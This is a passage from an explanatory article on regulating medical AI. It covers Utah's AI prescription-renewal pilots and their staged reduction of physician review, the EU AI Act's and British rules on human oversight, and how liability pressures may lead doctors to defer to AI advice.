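These pilots relax one safety requirement, human review, as the AI demonstrates that it performs well. The state requires monthly reports throughout. In the newer kind of pilot, where AI starts treatment, a severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

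The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it also requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. It has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of the pilots. The office considers starting a treatment a more serious responsibility than renewing one, so Nolla's lower pass mark fits this approach only because its creams carry little risk.

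The first row of the Doctronic column reflects a change to the contract. Originally, advance review could end after 250 prescriptions in total. Doctronic's list of drugs includes both allergy tablets and apixaban, a blood thinner, so a good record on allergy tablets could have ended advance review of blood thinners. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 prescriptions before its advance review can end. This addresses the risk that an average hides errors in a small group. Utah also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

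#### What the first results show

By the latest published account, Doctronic had not yet qualified for less review. Utah published five months of results from the pilot in May 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later described it as still in its first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

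For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals and 280 referrals. Physicians would want to hold back about 65 of the renewals and would consider about 87 of the referrals unnecessary. Without advance review, those 65 renewals would go straight to a pharmacy, though many might do no harm. In an update about three months into the pilot, the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But if the companies measure agreement the same way, 91% would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's.

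Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. If physicians overlook half of an AI's errors and never reject a correct renewal, 99% agreement means that the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the results, and the state has started an independent review. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the office now also expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. That comparison would show whether a 9% disagreement rate is unusual, but not whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

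Legion's thresholds show why a second stage is useful. To pass the first stage, the AI must exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, so physicians can disagree with it at most four times. If physicians would disagree with a system 3% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of passing. It would then almost certainly fail the second stage, which allows 9 disagreements in 1,000 requests, because about 30 would be expected. By then, up to 1,000 renewals would have gone to pharmacies without prior review.

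The final stage is much less likely to catch rare errors. If an AI issued 10,000 renewals a month and 10 contained a dangerous mistake, a 5% random sample would miss all 10 in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. Pharmacists can still question a renewal, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time, but they may not notice the mistake.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter in April 2026 asking the state to suspend the trial, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The American College of Physicians objects to approving renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or that a drug is causing harm.

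The Utah Department of Commerce declined to suspend Doctronic's prescription-renewal trial because physicians were still approving every renewal. That addresses the concern about the first phase, but the American College of Physicians' objection applies to the later ones. Doctronic defends those phases largely on the grounds of access, since all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. Easier renewals could prevent this, but the state had no robust evidence on such benefits when it published its three-month update.

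### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include medical devices whose AI needs an independent body's assessment before sale. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output.

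The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Accuracy isn't one of those factors, although a separate article requires a suitable level of accuracy throughout the system's life. A more accurate update therefore doesn't by itself reduce the duty of oversight, but a change that lets software act without approval can increase it.

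Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still accepted many planted errors, so a developer could warn every user about automation bias without helping them catch more mistakes. The duty to make oversight effective demands more than awareness. One way to show that a product meets it would be to test clinicians on cases where the AI is wrong.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. A second proposal, in December 2025, would regulate these devices mostly through medical device law instead of applying the Act's duties directly. European device law already requires evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards, in proportion to a device's risk class.

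Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has so far put more weight on monitoring. Rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use more actively, report serious incidents sooner, and produce safety reports more often for riskier classes of device. These duties vary with how serious the consequences of a device's failure could be, rather than with its accuracy. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

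### Liability for following AI and for rejecting it

Regulators decide which checks a medical AI product needs, but a doctor deciding whether to override it may think first about being sued. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its April 2024 policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and for any harm that results. Under the policy, doctors should be able to justify following the AI's advice, and if they depart from it, they should record their reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. The policy makes no exception for very accurate systems, but it doesn't bind state boards.

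Doctors can't blame the software for an error they miss, which by itself gives them a reason to check its output. But experiments with members of the public suggest that juries may put stronger pressure on doctors to agree with the software. In November 2026, Axios ran a report headlined "Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy".

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults each read one of four short stories about a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly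 improve participants' judgments of the doctor.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms tended to make them more forgiving of the radiologist.

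That defence should weaken as AI improves. If half of an AI's alerts are false, a radiologist who dismissed one can point to that rate. If only 1 in 20 is false, the same decision looks reckless to a jury that already knows the patient had a bleed. The legal risk of disagreeing with the AI may therefore grow as it becomes more accurate, although no law is intended to have that effect.

An invented example shows how this could change a doctor's decision. Suppose that harmed patients win 30% of cases in which the doctor followed wrong AI advice, and 60% of cases in which the doctor rejected correct advice. A doctor disagrees with the AI but believes it has a 40% chance of being right.

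| | Chance of harming the patient | Chance of harm followed by a lost case |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 60% | 18% |
| Override the AI | 40% | 24% |

Following the AI is legally safer for the doctor, even though overriding it is better for the patient. With these figures, following carries less legal risk whenever the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If juries treated wrongly following the AI and wrongly overriding it alike, the threshold would be one half, and the legally safer choice would also be the better one for the patient.

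Together, the federation's policy and the jurors' reactions can encourage doctors to defer to the AI. Doctors are responsible for the outcome either way, but following the AI gives them a ready explanation and spares them the written defence that disagreement calls for. They would then wrongly override the AI less often, which would help patients when it is usually right, but they would also correct fewer of its errors. Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's could add to the pressure to defer, because a patient's lawyer could then find a record of every disagreement.

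This evidence is limited because the participants read brief stories, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides, and many claims never reach a jury. The experiments also measured how people judge doctors, but not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid being judged. A doctor who rarely thinks about lawsuits, or who expects a hospital's insurer to pay, may not defer at all.

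In its contract with Doctronic, Utah's licensing division agreed not to penalise a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, as long as the clinician doesn't deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to insure themselves against AI-related harm or cover it from their own funds. TechTarget reports that Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello nevertheless considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an AI error injures someone. If the company clearly had to pay for such injuries, it would have a financial reason to find errors that physicians no longer look for.
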